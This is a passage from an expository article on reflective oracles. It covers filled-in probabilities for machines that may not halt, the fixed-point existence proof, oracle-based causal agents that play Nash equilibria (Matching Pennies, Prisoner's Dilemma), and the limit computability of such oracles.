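| 0.7 | Nothing | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because b = 0.2 is greater than 0.1 | 0 |

With this q, the oracle answers as if M output 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.5. This proper probability distribution is the completion of M. The oracle splits the non-halting probability of 0.5 into 0.2 for output 1 and 0.3 for output 0. With q = 0.3, all of the non-halting probability would go to output 0, and with q = 0.8 it would all go to output 1. The rules don't require the oracle to split it in the same proportion as the real outputs, which would give q = 0.6.

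A program can also turn M into a machine that always halts, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor did, by using the binary search that ends in each round with probability 1/2. The new machine outputs 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, so it gives each output at least as often as M does. With the 2014 oracle, the same search would always output 0 because M is not eligible, even though M outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

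To estimate q itself, the program can run the search without stopping early. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the search may go in a random direction if one of its thresholds equals q, but that it still converges to q.

### Machines that loop on some answers

When a machine consults the oracle about itself, a and b depend on the oracle's answers, so we have to check which answers are consistent with the behaviour they cause. In each row below, M calls O(M, 1/2).

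| What M does next | Probabilities of answer 1 that are consistent |
|---|---|
| Outputs the opposite of the answer (the liar machine) | 1/2 |
| Outputs the answer itself | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| Loops forever, whatever the answer | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Loops forever on 1, outputs 1 on 0 | Anything from 1/2 to 1 |
| Asks again on 1, outputs 1 on 0 | 1 |

The second machine always halts, but the rules still allow three possibilities. If the oracle always answers 1, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. The same is true of 0. If the oracle answers 1 half of the time, then a is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. So there can be several reflective oracles even if we consider only machines that halt.

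The machine that loops regardless of the oracle's answer has a = 0 and b = 0. The first rule requires a > p and the second requires b > 1 − p. Neither ever applies to this machine, because p and 1 − p are both at least 0. The filled-in value q can therefore be any number from 0 to 1. If q = 1, the oracle answers 1 for every threshold p below 1, as if M were certain to output 1.

Now take the machine that loops if the oracle answers 1 and outputs 1 if it answers 0. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The machine outputs 1 with probability a = 1 − x. It never outputs 0, so b = 0 and the second rule never applies.

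- Suppose that x is less than 1/2. Then a is greater than 1/2, and the first rule requires the oracle to answer 1 every time. That makes x equal to 1, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose that x is at least 1/2. Then a is at most 1/2, neither rule applies, and the oracle can keep answering 1 with probability x.

Every x from 1/2 to 1 is therefore consistent. This machine differs from the liar machine only after an answer of 1, when the liar machine outputs 0 and this one runs forever. For the liar machine, any x above 1/2 would make b greater than 1/2, and the second rule would then require an answer of 0. That doesn't happen here because a run that never ends, unlike an output of 0, does not count against the answer 1. The choice of x also affects how the machine behaves, since it halts with probability 1 − x, anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

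The last machine in the table had no consistent answer under the simple rule for halting machines. The oracle still has to answer 1 every time, so the machine runs forever and a = 0. The simple rule then required the answer 0. The new second rule doesn't, because b is also 0, so the oracle can keep answering 1.

The oracle answers yes when asked whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and because of that answer M never outputs anything. This is strange if we read the answer literally. For this machine, the answer describes only the filled-in value, which can be anything from 1/2 to 1.

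### The equations for one step

The existence proof in Appendix B starts with two sets of unknown numbers, each from 0 to 1. For every machine M and rational threshold p, query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to O(M, p). For every machine M, the oracle acts as if M had probability eval(M) of outputting 1, and eval(M) will turn out to be the filled-in value q.

A machine's description here includes everything on its tapes, so a machine that has already taken a few steps counts as a new machine with its own value of eval. This allows an equation for each kind of step.

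| First step of M | New value of eval(M) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary step that leads to N | eval(N) |
| A coin flip that leads to N with probability r and otherwise to N′ | r × eval(N) + (1 − r) × eval(N′) |
| A call O(K, p) that leads to N on answer 1 and to N′ on answer 0 | s × eval(N) + (1 − s) × eval(N′), where s = query(K, p) |
| Halting with output 1 | 1 |
| Halting with output 0 | 0 |
| Halting with any other output | Any number from 0 to 1 |

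The new value of query(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is greater than p and 0 if eval(M) is less than p. If they are equal, it can be any number from 0 to 1.

An assignment gives each of these unknowns a value. Let f map each assignment to the set of new assignments that the equations allow when they are applied to it. This set can contain more than one assignment because the equations leave some of the new values free. A fixed point is an assignment that belongs to its own set, so all the equations hold with the same values on both sides.

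For the machine that halts half of the time, a fixed point must satisfy eval(M) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × eval(L), where L is the loop. If each step of L leads back to L, its equation is eval(L) = eval(L), which any number satisfies. Setting eval(L) = 0.4 gives eval(M) = 0.5, the filled-in value we used in the table of thresholds.

Both kinds of unknown, query and eval, appear in the equation for the machine M that loops if the oracle answers 1 and outputs 1 if it answers 0. Let x be query(M, 1/2) and let v be eval(L). Then eval(M) = x × v + (1 − x) × 1. If v is less than 1/2, the only solution has eval(M) = 1/2, where the oracle can randomise, and solving for x gives x = 1/(2 − 2v).

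| Filled-in value v of the loop | Probability x of answer 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 or more | 1 |

If v = 0, the oracle treats looping as an output of 0. The machine then has the same equations as the liar machine, so x must be 1/2. As v rises, looping counts less against an answer of 1, and the oracle can give that answer more often.

### Finding the fixed point

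Solving the equations for one machine is easy, but the proof requires solving them for all machines at once. Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees a solution under the following conditions.

1. The set of assignments must be non-empty, convex and compact. It is convex because the average of two assignments is also an assignment. It is compact because each unknown lies between 0 and 1, and Tychonoff's theorem says that a product of compact sets is compact, even if there are infinitely many of them.
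2. For every assignment, f must give a non-empty set of new assignments. It does, because we can always calculate the right-hand side of each equation and choose any number where the value is free.
3. Each of these sets must be convex and closed. The equations either determine a new value completely or allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, and both a single point and an interval are convex and closed.
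4. The graph of f must be closed. Suppose we have a sequence of assignments that converges, and for each of them we pick a permitted new assignment, so that the new assignments converge as well. The limit of the new assignments must then be permitted for the limit of the original ones.

The fourth condition is the hardest to verify. For eval, it follows from the equations, because each new value is a sum of products of at most three old values, and we can take the limit on both sides.

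For query there are three cases. Suppose p is 0.5. If the values of eval(M) converge to 0.6, they are all above 0.5 from some point on, so the new values of query(M, p) are all 1 from then on and their limit is 1, as it should be. If the values of eval(M) converge to a number below 0.5, the same argument gives 0. If they converge to exactly 0.5, they might do so from above, as 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, which makes the new values of query all 1, or from below, which makes them all 0. Both limits are acceptable because any value of query is permitted when eval(M) equals p. If the definition required one particular answer at equality, one of these sequences would violate the condition.

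Checking the fourth condition with sequences is valid only if the space has a suitable notion of distance. Cole Wyeth raised this in a comment on the January post, calling it a nitpick. The space has one because there are only countably many machines and rational thresholds. Wyeth and colleagues included this missing step in their own version of the proof.

### From the fixed point to the two rules

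Kakutani's theorem supplies values that satisfy all the equations, but each equation describes only a single step. We still have to show that eval(M) agrees with what M does when it runs with this oracle, which the proof does by induction on the running time.

For a machine M, let a(T) be the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and b(T) the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. The claim is that eval(M) is at least a(T) and at most 1 − b(T) for every M and every T.

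If T is 0, the machine has not output anything yet, so a(0) and b(0) are both 0. The claim is then only that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1, which is true of every assignment.

Suppose that the claim holds for every machine with T steps, and consider M with T + 1 steps. If M halts on its first step with output 0 or 1, its equation gives eval(M) the correct value. If it halts with some other output, a and b are both 0, so any value satisfies the claim. Otherwise M moves to one or two new states, each with some probability. Its chance of outputting 1 within T + 1 steps is the average of the chances from those states within T steps, weighted by their probabilities. The equation makes eval(M) the average of the values of eval for those states, with the same weights. By assumption, each of these values is at least the chance of outputting 1 from that state within T steps, so eval(M) is at least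 a(T + 1). The same argument with output 0 gives the upper limit.

As T grows, a(T) approaches a and b(T) approaches b, so eval(M) lies between a and 1 − b. The two rules follow from these bounds. If a is greater than p, then eval(M) is greater than p, so query(M, p) is 1. If b is greater than 1 − p, then eval(M) is less than p, so query(M, p) is 0.

The induction limits the oracle's freedom, as in the case of a machine M that flips a fair coin until it gets heads and then outputs 1. If each flip takes one step and the output takes another, a(2) is 1/2, a(3) is 3/4, a(4) is 7/8, and so on. Since eval(M) must be at least as large as every number in this sequence, it must be 1. Endless tails have probability zero, so there is no remaining probability for the oracle to assign.

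### Why this proof does not need halting

The 2014 proof worked directly with the probability a that M outputs 1 over its whole run, so it needed a step limit within which M would almost certainly halt.

In the 2015 proof, eval(M) is a separate unknown. The equations relate it only to the values for the next step, so finding the fixed point never involves running M to the end. The proof considers M's actual run only afterwards, in the induction, when the oracle is already fixed. The induction holds for every T, so it doesn't need a particular T by which M has probably halted. If some probability of not having halted remains however large T becomes, eval(M) can lie anywhere in the gap this leaves.

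The earlier proof failed for the machine that asks again on every 1 and outputs 1 on the first 0, because its probability a of outputting 1 jumps from 1 to 0 when the probability x of answer 1 reaches 1. But the equation for this machine is eval(M) = x × eval(M) + (1 − x). For x below 1, its only solution is eval(M) = 1. When x is 1, the equation becomes eval(M) = eval(M), and every number from 0 to 1 is a solution, including 1. Kakutani's theorem allows new solutions to appear in the limit, as long as the limits of the old solutions are still solutions.

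### More than two outputs, and answers fixed in advance

Wyeth and colleagues extended the proof to machines with any finite number of possible outputs. Each output has a filled-in value, which must be at least the real probability of that output, and the values must add up to 1. Suppose a machine outputs red, green and blue with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and otherwise loops. The value for red can be at most 0.7, since the values for green and blue add up to at least 0.3. In the proof, eval(M) becomes a probability distribution instead of a single number. The equations still work because a weighted average of probability distributions is also a probability distribution. An output of the wrong type, such as an observation where an action is required, counts as a failure to halt.

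One can also choose some of the oracle's answers in advance. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, for any oracle and any set of questions, there is another oracle that follows the rules on those questions and matches the first on all others. Their proof holds the new value of query constant for questions outside the set. The answers chosen in advance may break the rules.

Wyeth and colleagues considered a machine that loops forever on every input. The rules let one choose any filled-in value for each input, and the proof then supplies consistent answers to all the remaining questions. If the inputs are strings of earlier bits, the chosen values can be the next-bit probabilities of any distribution over infinite strings, even one that no ordinary program can compute. A machine with access to that oracle can then generate strings from the distribution by querying the oracle about the looping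 machine. No single oracle works for every distribution, because there are only countably many machines and uncountably many distributions.

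## How agents with a reflective oracle choose and play games

Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used a reflective oracle to build an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The agent is a program inside a larger program that represents its world, which can also contain other agents of the same kind.

### A world program that contains the agent

The world program W simulates everything that happens and outputs a description of the outcome. At some point it runs the agent's program, A, and uses the output as the agent's action. If the agent is unsure which world it lives in, each of its hypotheses is a world program, and W picks one at random, according to the agent's probabilities, and runs it. W therefore represents both chance events in the world and the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in.

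The agent follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by the consequences it causes. If the agent is a robot in a cellular automaton, one could simulate the grid twice, replacing the signal from the robot's decision-making component with a 0 and then with a 1, and compare the results. For any world W, the program W_A(a) makes this kind of replacement by running W with the action a in place of the agent's output. Since the agent actually takes the action that A outputs, W must give the same result as W_A with that action as input.

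A utility function u gives each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. This range loses no generality, because multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which action is better.

The agent asks the oracle about a machine that compares the average utilities of W_A(0) and W_A(1). If the agent instead tried to estimate these averages by running both many times, and the world contained another agent doing the same, the two would simulate each other forever.

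### The comparison machine

The comparison machine E works in three steps.

1. Run W_A(1) and look up the utility of the outcome, u(1).
2. Run W_A(0) and look up the utility of the outcome, u(0).
3. Output 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, and otherwise output 0.

The difference in utilities is between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result gives a probability. The agent's whole program is to call O(E, 1/2) and take the answer as its action.

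In the paper's example, the agent gets $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. Dividing by $20 gives utilities of 1 and 0.75, so E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is less than 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes action 0 and gets $20. If we instead rescale the utilities so that $20 is worth 1 and $15 is worth 0, E never outputs 1, and the oracle still answers 0.

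The method also works when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the agent believes that action 0 pays $20 with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4, while action 1 always pays $15. Action 0 is worth $12 on average, so action 1 is better. If E's run of W_A(0) pays $20, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, as before. If it pays nothing, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.875. The total probability is 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.575, so the oracle has to answer 1. E runs each version of the world only once, but the oracle's answer depends on E's total probability of outputting 1, which averages over all possible runs.

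Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that the agent maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on the question O(E, 1/2), meaning it follows the rule for halting machines there. The proof uses the fact that E outputs 1 with probability (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2, where U(1) and U(0) are the expected utilities of the two actions.

- If U(1) is greater than U(0), this probability is above 1/2. The rule requires the answer 1, which is the better action.
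- If U(1) is less than U(0), the probability is below 1/2. The rule requires the answer 0, which is again the better action.
- If they are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2. The rule allows any answer, and both actions are equally good.

In every case, the answers that the rule allows lead the agent to exactly the actions that maximise expected utility. The converse also holds, because an oracle that sometimes broke the rule on this question would sometimes make the agent take the worse action.

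An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the third with the better of those, and so on. A table of rational utilities is not enough for an agent that adds up rewards over an infinite future, because the total may be any real number. In an earlier sketch of the agent, Fallenstein dealt with this by using a machine that outputs narrower and narrower intervals around r, the probability with which E should output 1. If the first interval runs from 0.5 to 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.25, and otherwise waits for the next interval. This is equivalent to picking a random point between 0 and 1 and outputting 1 if the point is below r. E can stop as soon as the point falls outside the interval, which is certain to happen eventually.

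### Where the construction assumes halting

Fallenstein and colleagues assume that W_A(0) and W_A(1) both halt with probability 1 and output an outcome that u assigns a value to. If one of them might run forever, E might too, and the rule for halting machines then doesn't constrain the oracle's answer. An agent that considers such worlds also needs a way to value a run with no outcome.

The agent makes one call to the oracle and outputs the answer, so it always halts and other programs can run it safely. Suppose a world contains two agents. The first agent's comparison machine runs the world, and the world runs the second agent. The second agent gets its answer from the oracle in a single step, so its comparison machine doesn't have to be run and the simulation ends there.

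The agent would also have been eligible under the 2014 definition.

### Several agents in one world

When the world contains n agents, a program F takes their n actions and outputs what happens. For each agent i, the program W_i(a) runs the other agents and passes their actions to F, with a as agent i's action. Agent i has its own utility function and comparison machine E_i, and its program is the call O(E_i, 1/2). These definitions are circular, since E_1 runs the second agent, which calls the oracle on E_2, which runs the first agent. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist.

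This world defines a game in strategic form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes such a game as a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility for each player from every combination of actions. All players choose once, without knowing the others' choices. Here, agent i's utility from a combination of actions is its average utility over the runs of F with those actions.

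Let s_i be the probability that agent i takes action 1. By Theorem 4.1, these probabilities are a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all n questions O(E_i, 1/2). In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that do at least as well as any other against the other players' strategies. W_i runs the other agents' real programs, so its outcomes have the same probabilities as if agent i faced those strategies. By Theorem 3.1, agent i therefore meets the equilibrium condition exactly when the oracle is reflective on the question about E_i. Applying this to every agent gives the theorem.

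So any reflective oracle makes these agents play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for any equilibrium of a game with rational utilities, there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it:

1. Start with an oracle that answers 1 to each question O(E_i, 1/2) with the equilibrium probability s_i. The other answers can be anything.
2. By Theorem 4.1, this oracle is reflective on these n questions.
3. As the previous section explained, one can fix some answers in advance and find an oracle that follows the rules on all other questions. Fix the n answers and take such an oracle.
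4. F only has to look up the outcome in a table, so the comparison machines make no calls except the n questions. They behave the same with the new oracle as with the old one, and the n fixed answers are still correct.

Fallenstein and colleagues also went from games to oracles, using Nash equilibria to construct oracles for certain finite sets of questions.

The theorem explains where the randomness in a mixed strategy comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether players who use mixed strategies actually randomise or whether the probabilities only represent other players' uncertainty about them. These agents do act at random, but all their randomness comes from the oracle, which may answer at random only if both actions are equally good.

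### Matching Pennies with an oracle

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads and action 0 be tails. The winner gets utility 1 and the loser gets 0. Let x be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and y the probability that the second player does.

The first player's comparison machine, E₁, runs the second player twice, once to test heads and once to test tails. The two runs make separate calls to the oracle, so their results may differ.

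| Second player's choice when E₁ tests heads | Second player's choice when E₁ tests tails | Probability that E₁ outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | 1/2 |
| Tails | Heads | 1/2 |
| Tails | Tails | 0 |

The first row has probability y², and the second and third each have probability y(1 − y). E₁ therefore outputs 1 with probability y² + y(1 − y), which is y. The second player wants the pennies to differ, so by the same calculation E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

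The oracle's answers must be correct about both machines, so each player always makes the best reply to the other, unless the other chooses heads exactly half the time. As we saw, these best replies form a cycle, so the only consistent values are x = 1/2 and y = 1/2. Both machines then output 1 with probability 1/2, and the oracle may answer both players at random. The two players together behave like the liar machine, except that the contradiction takes two steps to appear.

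Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with a condition that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard called self-ratification. An action ratifies itself if it is still the best action after the agent treats choosing it as evidence about the world. Suppose each player can predict the other. If the first player chooses heads, that is evidence that the second player has predicted heads and chosen tails, so the first player would rather have chosen tails. Heads therefore doesn't ratify itself, and neither does tails, but flipping a fair coin does.

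### Why separate calls must be independent

These results require separate calls to the oracle to be independent. Fallenstein and Taylor discussed this requirement in 2014, after Taylor proposed finding an oracle for a finite set of questions by treating each question as a player in a game and the player's action as the oracle's answer. Under this proposal, a program that asked the same question twice had to get the same answer.

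Fallenstein objected with an example from Matching Pennies. The first player makes the call O(E₁, 1/2) and follows the answer. The second player makes the same call to predict the first player's move, then does the opposite. If both calls return the same answer, the second player wins every time. The first player would do better to flip a coin instead, so the agent's program is no longer the best one.

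If the calls are independent, the second player's call doesn't reveal the first player's choice. The second player then chooses heads with probability 1 − x. The oracle's answer about E₁ is correct only if x is 1/2, so each player wins half of the time.

Taylor replied that her version required equal answers only within a single program. The two players are different programs, so the oracle could give them different answers. This deals with the example, but a program then can't get a second independent answer to the same question, which E₁ needed when it ran the second player twice. The published definition makes all calls independent, and Kusum also specifies that each call "uses fresh randomness".

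*MIRIx Stanford report*, an account of a May 2015 workshop, later dropped the independence assumption by considering an oracle that settles all its answers in one random draw, so that answers to different questions can be correlated. If causal agents use this oracle, each agent responds optimally to the distribution of the others' actions but ignores any correlation between their actions and its own. The report calls the result a joint Nash equilibrium. This condition is too weak to exclude Fallenstein's example. Suppose that half of the time the first player chooses heads and the second chooses tails, and otherwise they do the reverse. Each player faces an opponent who chooses heads with probability 1/2, so neither has a reason to change, even though the first player always loses.

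The forum post *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* fixes this by changing the questions. Each question is about what the other answers are likely to be, given its own answer. If the first player's answer is to choose heads, and the second player always gets tails when that happens, then heads is the wrong answer. With these questions, causal agents play a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's best choice is to follow their own signal, given what it reveals about the others' signals. Traffic lights work this way, since a driver who sees green can expect the crossing traffic to have red. To avoid the liar machine's problem, a question is not allowed to depend on its own answer. The post covers only finite sets of machines that provably always halt.

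### The oracle chooses the equilibrium

Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and the agents' programs don't determine which one they play. Suppose both players in the pennies game win if the pennies match. Then E₁ outputs 1 with probability y and E₂ outputs 1 with probability x. The oracle can make both players always choose heads, always choose tails, or each choose at random. All three are equilibria, but in the last one the players win only half the time.

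In 2014, a commenter on Fallenstein's first post asked whether bargaining problems were now "outsourced" to the oracle. One such problem is the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Almost any division can be an equilibrium of this game if the second player would reject a smaller share. Fallenstein agreed that the oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play, but would not quite call an oracle a method of choosing equilibria. If two methods pick the same equilibrium in a game, we can't tell from the oracle's answers about that game which method produced them.

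Fallenstein also noted that many oracles correspond to each equilibrium, because an oracle answers questions about every other machine too. So jessicata overstates the correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria by describing it as one-to-one.

The oracle's choice is arguably useful, because players need some way to reach consistent beliefs about each other. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. But this doesn't explain why the players should have that oracle and not another, so whoever supplies the oracle, rather than the players, faces the problem of choosing an equilibrium.

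Others have tried to restrict which oracles are acceptable. Game theorists do something similar when they exclude implausible equilibria, such as those that would no longer hold if players occasionally acted by mistake. *MIRIx Stanford report* applies this test to oracles by adding a little noise to every call. An oracle passes only if it is the limit of reflective oracles for the noisy programs as the noise goes to zero.

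*Cooperative oracles introduction*, another forum post, proposes choosing an oracle whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other oracle would make one player better off without making another worse off. This rule excludes nothing if it is applied to all machines at once, because every machine with a utility function has a counterpart with the opposite utilities, and any change that helps one hurts the other. The post therefore counts only the machines on which a game depends. For example, if a bystander wants two players to do badly, its utility doesn't count in their game as long as neither player's program refers to it.

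### Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The same commenter asked whether these agents would defect in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Let action 1 be cooperation, and let y be the probability that the other player cooperates. With the payoffs divided by 3, cooperation has expected utility 2y/3, and defection has expected utility 2y/3 + 1/3. The difference is −1/3 for every y, so E outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. This is below 1/2, so every reflective oracle has to answer 0, and both agents defect.

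This is true even if the players are exact copies. The counterfactual program W_i replaces only one agent's action and runs the other agent as usual, so it never models both agents changing their actions together. Fallenstein confirmed that the agents defect and added that this was not meant as a desirable feature.

A cooperative oracle wouldn't help these agents, because it can only choose among consistent outcomes and they have only one. To reach a different outcome, their programs would have to change. *Cooperative oracles introduction* gives the example of two players who each cooperate with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent, and a cooperative oracle would choose 1.

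*Reflective oracles and superationality* describes a program that uses an ordinary reflective oracle to push the outcome towards cooperation. The program estimates both players' action probabilities to within a very small error. If a slight change in both players' probabilities would benefit both, it makes its own part of the change. Suppose it estimates that both players cooperate with probability 0.3. Both would gain from more cooperation, so the program follows the estimate 90% of the time and cooperates the other 10%. It then cooperates with probability 0.37, so the estimate of 0.3 was wrong. Since a reflective oracle can't give a wrong estimate, the only possible outcomes are those where no slight change would benefit both players. In this game, that means at least one of them almost always cooperates.

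That player may be the program itself. Against an opponent that always defects, the program has to cooperate almost all the time and gets close to 0. Since the program can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, the post adds a rule that it defects if its expected payoff is clearly below 1. Two copies of the new program still reach an outcome close to Pareto optimal, with each getting about 1 or more. A program can also demand a larger share, but two programs that both demand too much will defect against each other. The post concludes that doing better against some opponents generally means doing worse against others.

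Another approach keeps the comparison of expected utilities but changes the decision theory. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what an agent would expect to happen on learning that it had taken that action. *MIRIx Stanford report* considers players who almost always both cooperate and otherwise both defect. A player who cooperates can then expect a payoff of 2, and one who defects can expect 1, so cooperation is the better choice. In the comments, the report's author conceded that its definition of an evidential equilibrium was probably wrong, and later withdrew a proposed replacement.

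This argument works only if the players' actions are correlated. According to the report, players in a Nash equilibrium act independently, so causal and evidential reasoning lead to the same actions. Independent oracle calls have the same effect, because an agent that already knows the oracle's probabilities learns nothing about its copy from its own choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces correlation by making agents uncertain about which program they are running, so they have to predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. If such an agent believes the other player is its copy, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

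## What it takes to compute a reflective oracle, and why it cannot decide halting

The agents in the previous section get the oracle's answers in a single step. No ordinary program could supply those answers, but there is a program whose guesses converge to the answers of one particular reflective oracle.

### Why no program can compute the answers

To compute an oracle, a program would have to take any question and any margin of error and return, to within that margin, the probability that the oracle answers 1.

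Suppose some program did this for a reflective oracle O. Let M be a variant of the liar machine that runs this program instead of calling O. M computes, to within 1/3, the probability that O(M, 1/2) returns 1. It outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. M flips no coins and makes no oracle calls, so it always halts with the same output.

- If M always outputs 1, O must answer 1 every time. The computed result is then at least 2/3, so M outputs 0.
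- If M always outputs 0, O must answer 0 every time. The computed result is then at most 1/3, so M outputs 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such program exists. The original liar machine avoids the contradiction because a call gives it one random answer, whereas M computes the probability. Leike and colleagues mention an argument like this but don't write it out.

Another proof shows that the problem arises even without self-reference. A program that answers yes or no on some inputs and runs forever on the rest computes a partial function.

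1. Let f be a partial function with values 0 and 1. For each input x, let M_x be the machine that runs f's program on x and outputs the result.
2. If f(x) is 1, the oracle must answer 1 to O(M_x, 1/2). If f(x) is 0, it must answer 0. If the program runs forever on x, the oracle can answer 1 with any probability.
3. If we could compute these probabilities to within 1/3, we could round each one to 0 or 1. This would give a total function g, defined on every input, that agrees with f wherever f has a value.
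4. For some f this is impossible. Let f(x) run the program x on its own text, and return 1 if the output is 0 and 0 if the output is anything else. Suppose that a program e computes g. On its own text, e outputs g(e), which is 0 or 1, so f(e) is the opposite of g(e). But g has to agree with f.

None of the machines M_x calls the oracle, so an oracle that answered only about ordinary programs would also be uncomputable if it had to give an answer for those that never halt.

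A program that flips coins can't imitate the oracle either. If it were certain to halt and gave each answer with the right probability, another program could follow every possible sequence of coin flips until the unfinished ones had a total probability below the margin of error. The second program would then compute the oracle's probabilities, which no program can do.

### Guesses that converge

A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to it, even if nobody can tell when the guesses have become accurate. Whether a given program halts is limit computable. A second program can run the first, guess "no" while it is running, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The guess changes at most once, but however long it has been "no", it might still change.

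The 2015 existence proof gives no such guesses. It shows that the equations for all machines have a solution, but not how to find one. Wyeth and colleagues recall that the oracle's completions seemed like they might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many alternations of "for every" and "there is" are needed to state them. Leike and colleagues showed in their Theorem 6 that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which places it low in this hierarchy. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike credits Fallenstein with a sketch of the proof.

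The 2014 oracle is not limit computable, because it could settle every statement of the form "for every m there is an n such that ...", and no program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer for every such statement. Filling in answers for machines that might not halt therefore made the oracle easier to approximate as well as easier to use.

### Searching for an oracle

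The program that makes the guesses builds the oracle up from finite pieces.

1. It lists all the questions as Q1, Q2, Q3 and so on. This is possible because a question consists of a machine, an input and a rational threshold, all of which have finite descriptions.
2. At level k, it considers *k-partial oracles*. A k-partial oracle answers only the first k questions, and each of its probabilities is a multiple of 1/2^k. At level 1 there are three of them, which answer 1 to Q1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. (Leike and colleagues say there are two, which is a slip that doesn't affect the proof.) At level 2 there are 25.
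3. It tests each k-partial oracle by running the machines in the first k questions for k steps. A run stops without output if the machine asks a question beyond Qk. When the machine asks one of the first k questions, the test lowers the probability of each answer by 1/2^k, or to zero if it was smaller than that, and stops the run without output the rest of the time. If a 3-partial oracle answers 1 with probability 1/2, for example, the machine gets a 1 with probability 3/8, gets a 0 with probability 3/8, and stops with probability 1/4.
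4. The k-partial oracle passes if it satisfies the two rules for the first k questions, using the probabilities of output 1 and output 0 from these test runs.
5. A (k + 1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if it changes each of the first k answers by at most 1/2^(k+1). The program looks for an extension that passes. If there isn't one, it goes back a level and tries another partial oracle there.

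The deductions in step 3 allow for rounding error in the partial oracle's probabilities by leaving out any output that might be due to it. If the partial oracle is close enough to a real one, the test never overestimates a or b, so any rule that applies in the test also applies to the real oracle.

Suppose that Q1 is the question O(M, 1/2) about the liar machine, that M takes three steps to produce its output, and that we can ignore all the other questions. Let v be the partial oracle's probability of answering 1. From level 3 on, M outputs 1 in the test with probability 1 − v − 1/2^k and 0 with probability v − 1/2^k. The partial oracle passes only if v is within 1/2^k of 1/2. If the program always tries the smallest value first, the search begins like this:

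| Level | Values it can try | Values that pass | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 | All, because M has not finished | Takes 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/4 | Both, for the same reason | Takes 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1/8 | Neither | Goes back to level 2 and takes 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 3/8 | Takes 3/8 |
| 4 | 5/16, 3/8, 7/16 | 7/16 | Takes 7/16 |
| 5 | 13/32, 7/16, 15/32 | 15/32 | Takes 15/32 |

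The values then continue to rise towards 1/2, the only answer a reflective oracle can give.

### Why the search succeeds

The search must be able to go on forever, must eventually stop changing its choice at each level, and must converge to a reflective oracle.

The search can go on forever because there is at least one infinite path. Any reflective oracle gives such a path when its probabilities are rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/2^k at each level k. If the test finds that a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the same is true with the original oracle, so the original answer is 1 and rounding doesn't change it. The same reasoning applies to the answer 0, so every rounded version passes the test. Each version also extends the one before. If the original probability is 0.3, the rounded values are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 5/16, and each change is within the allowed limit.

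The program may choose a partial oracle that can't be extended indefinitely, but it will eventually abandon that choice. Each partial oracle has only finitely many extensions at the next level, so if no path from it is infinite, the program has only finitely many partial oracles to try before it goes back. It therefore changes its choice at each level only finitely many times. As these choices settle, its answers to any one question change by smaller and smaller amounts and converge.

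Finally, suppose that M outputs 1 with probability greater than p when it uses the limiting oracle. Then M already outputs 1 with probability greater than p within some finite number of steps. M can make only finitely many queries in that time. At high enough levels, the partial oracle's answers to all of them are nearly exact and the deductions are tiny, so the test also gives a probability greater than p. The partial oracle must therefore answer 1 at every such level, and so must the limiting oracle. The second rule follows in the same way.

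Leike and colleagues deducted only half as much, 1/2^(k+1). They claimed that the probabilities found by the test never fall from one level to the next, which isn't always true with the smaller deduction. At level 2, an answer of 1/2 gives the machine a 1 with probability 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. At level 3, the answer may drop to 3/8, which lowers the probability to 3/8 − 1/16 = 5/16. Wyeth and colleagues use the larger deduction, 1/2^k, which makes the probability 1/4 at both levels. The theorem holds either way, since the probability found by the test only has to exceed p eventually.

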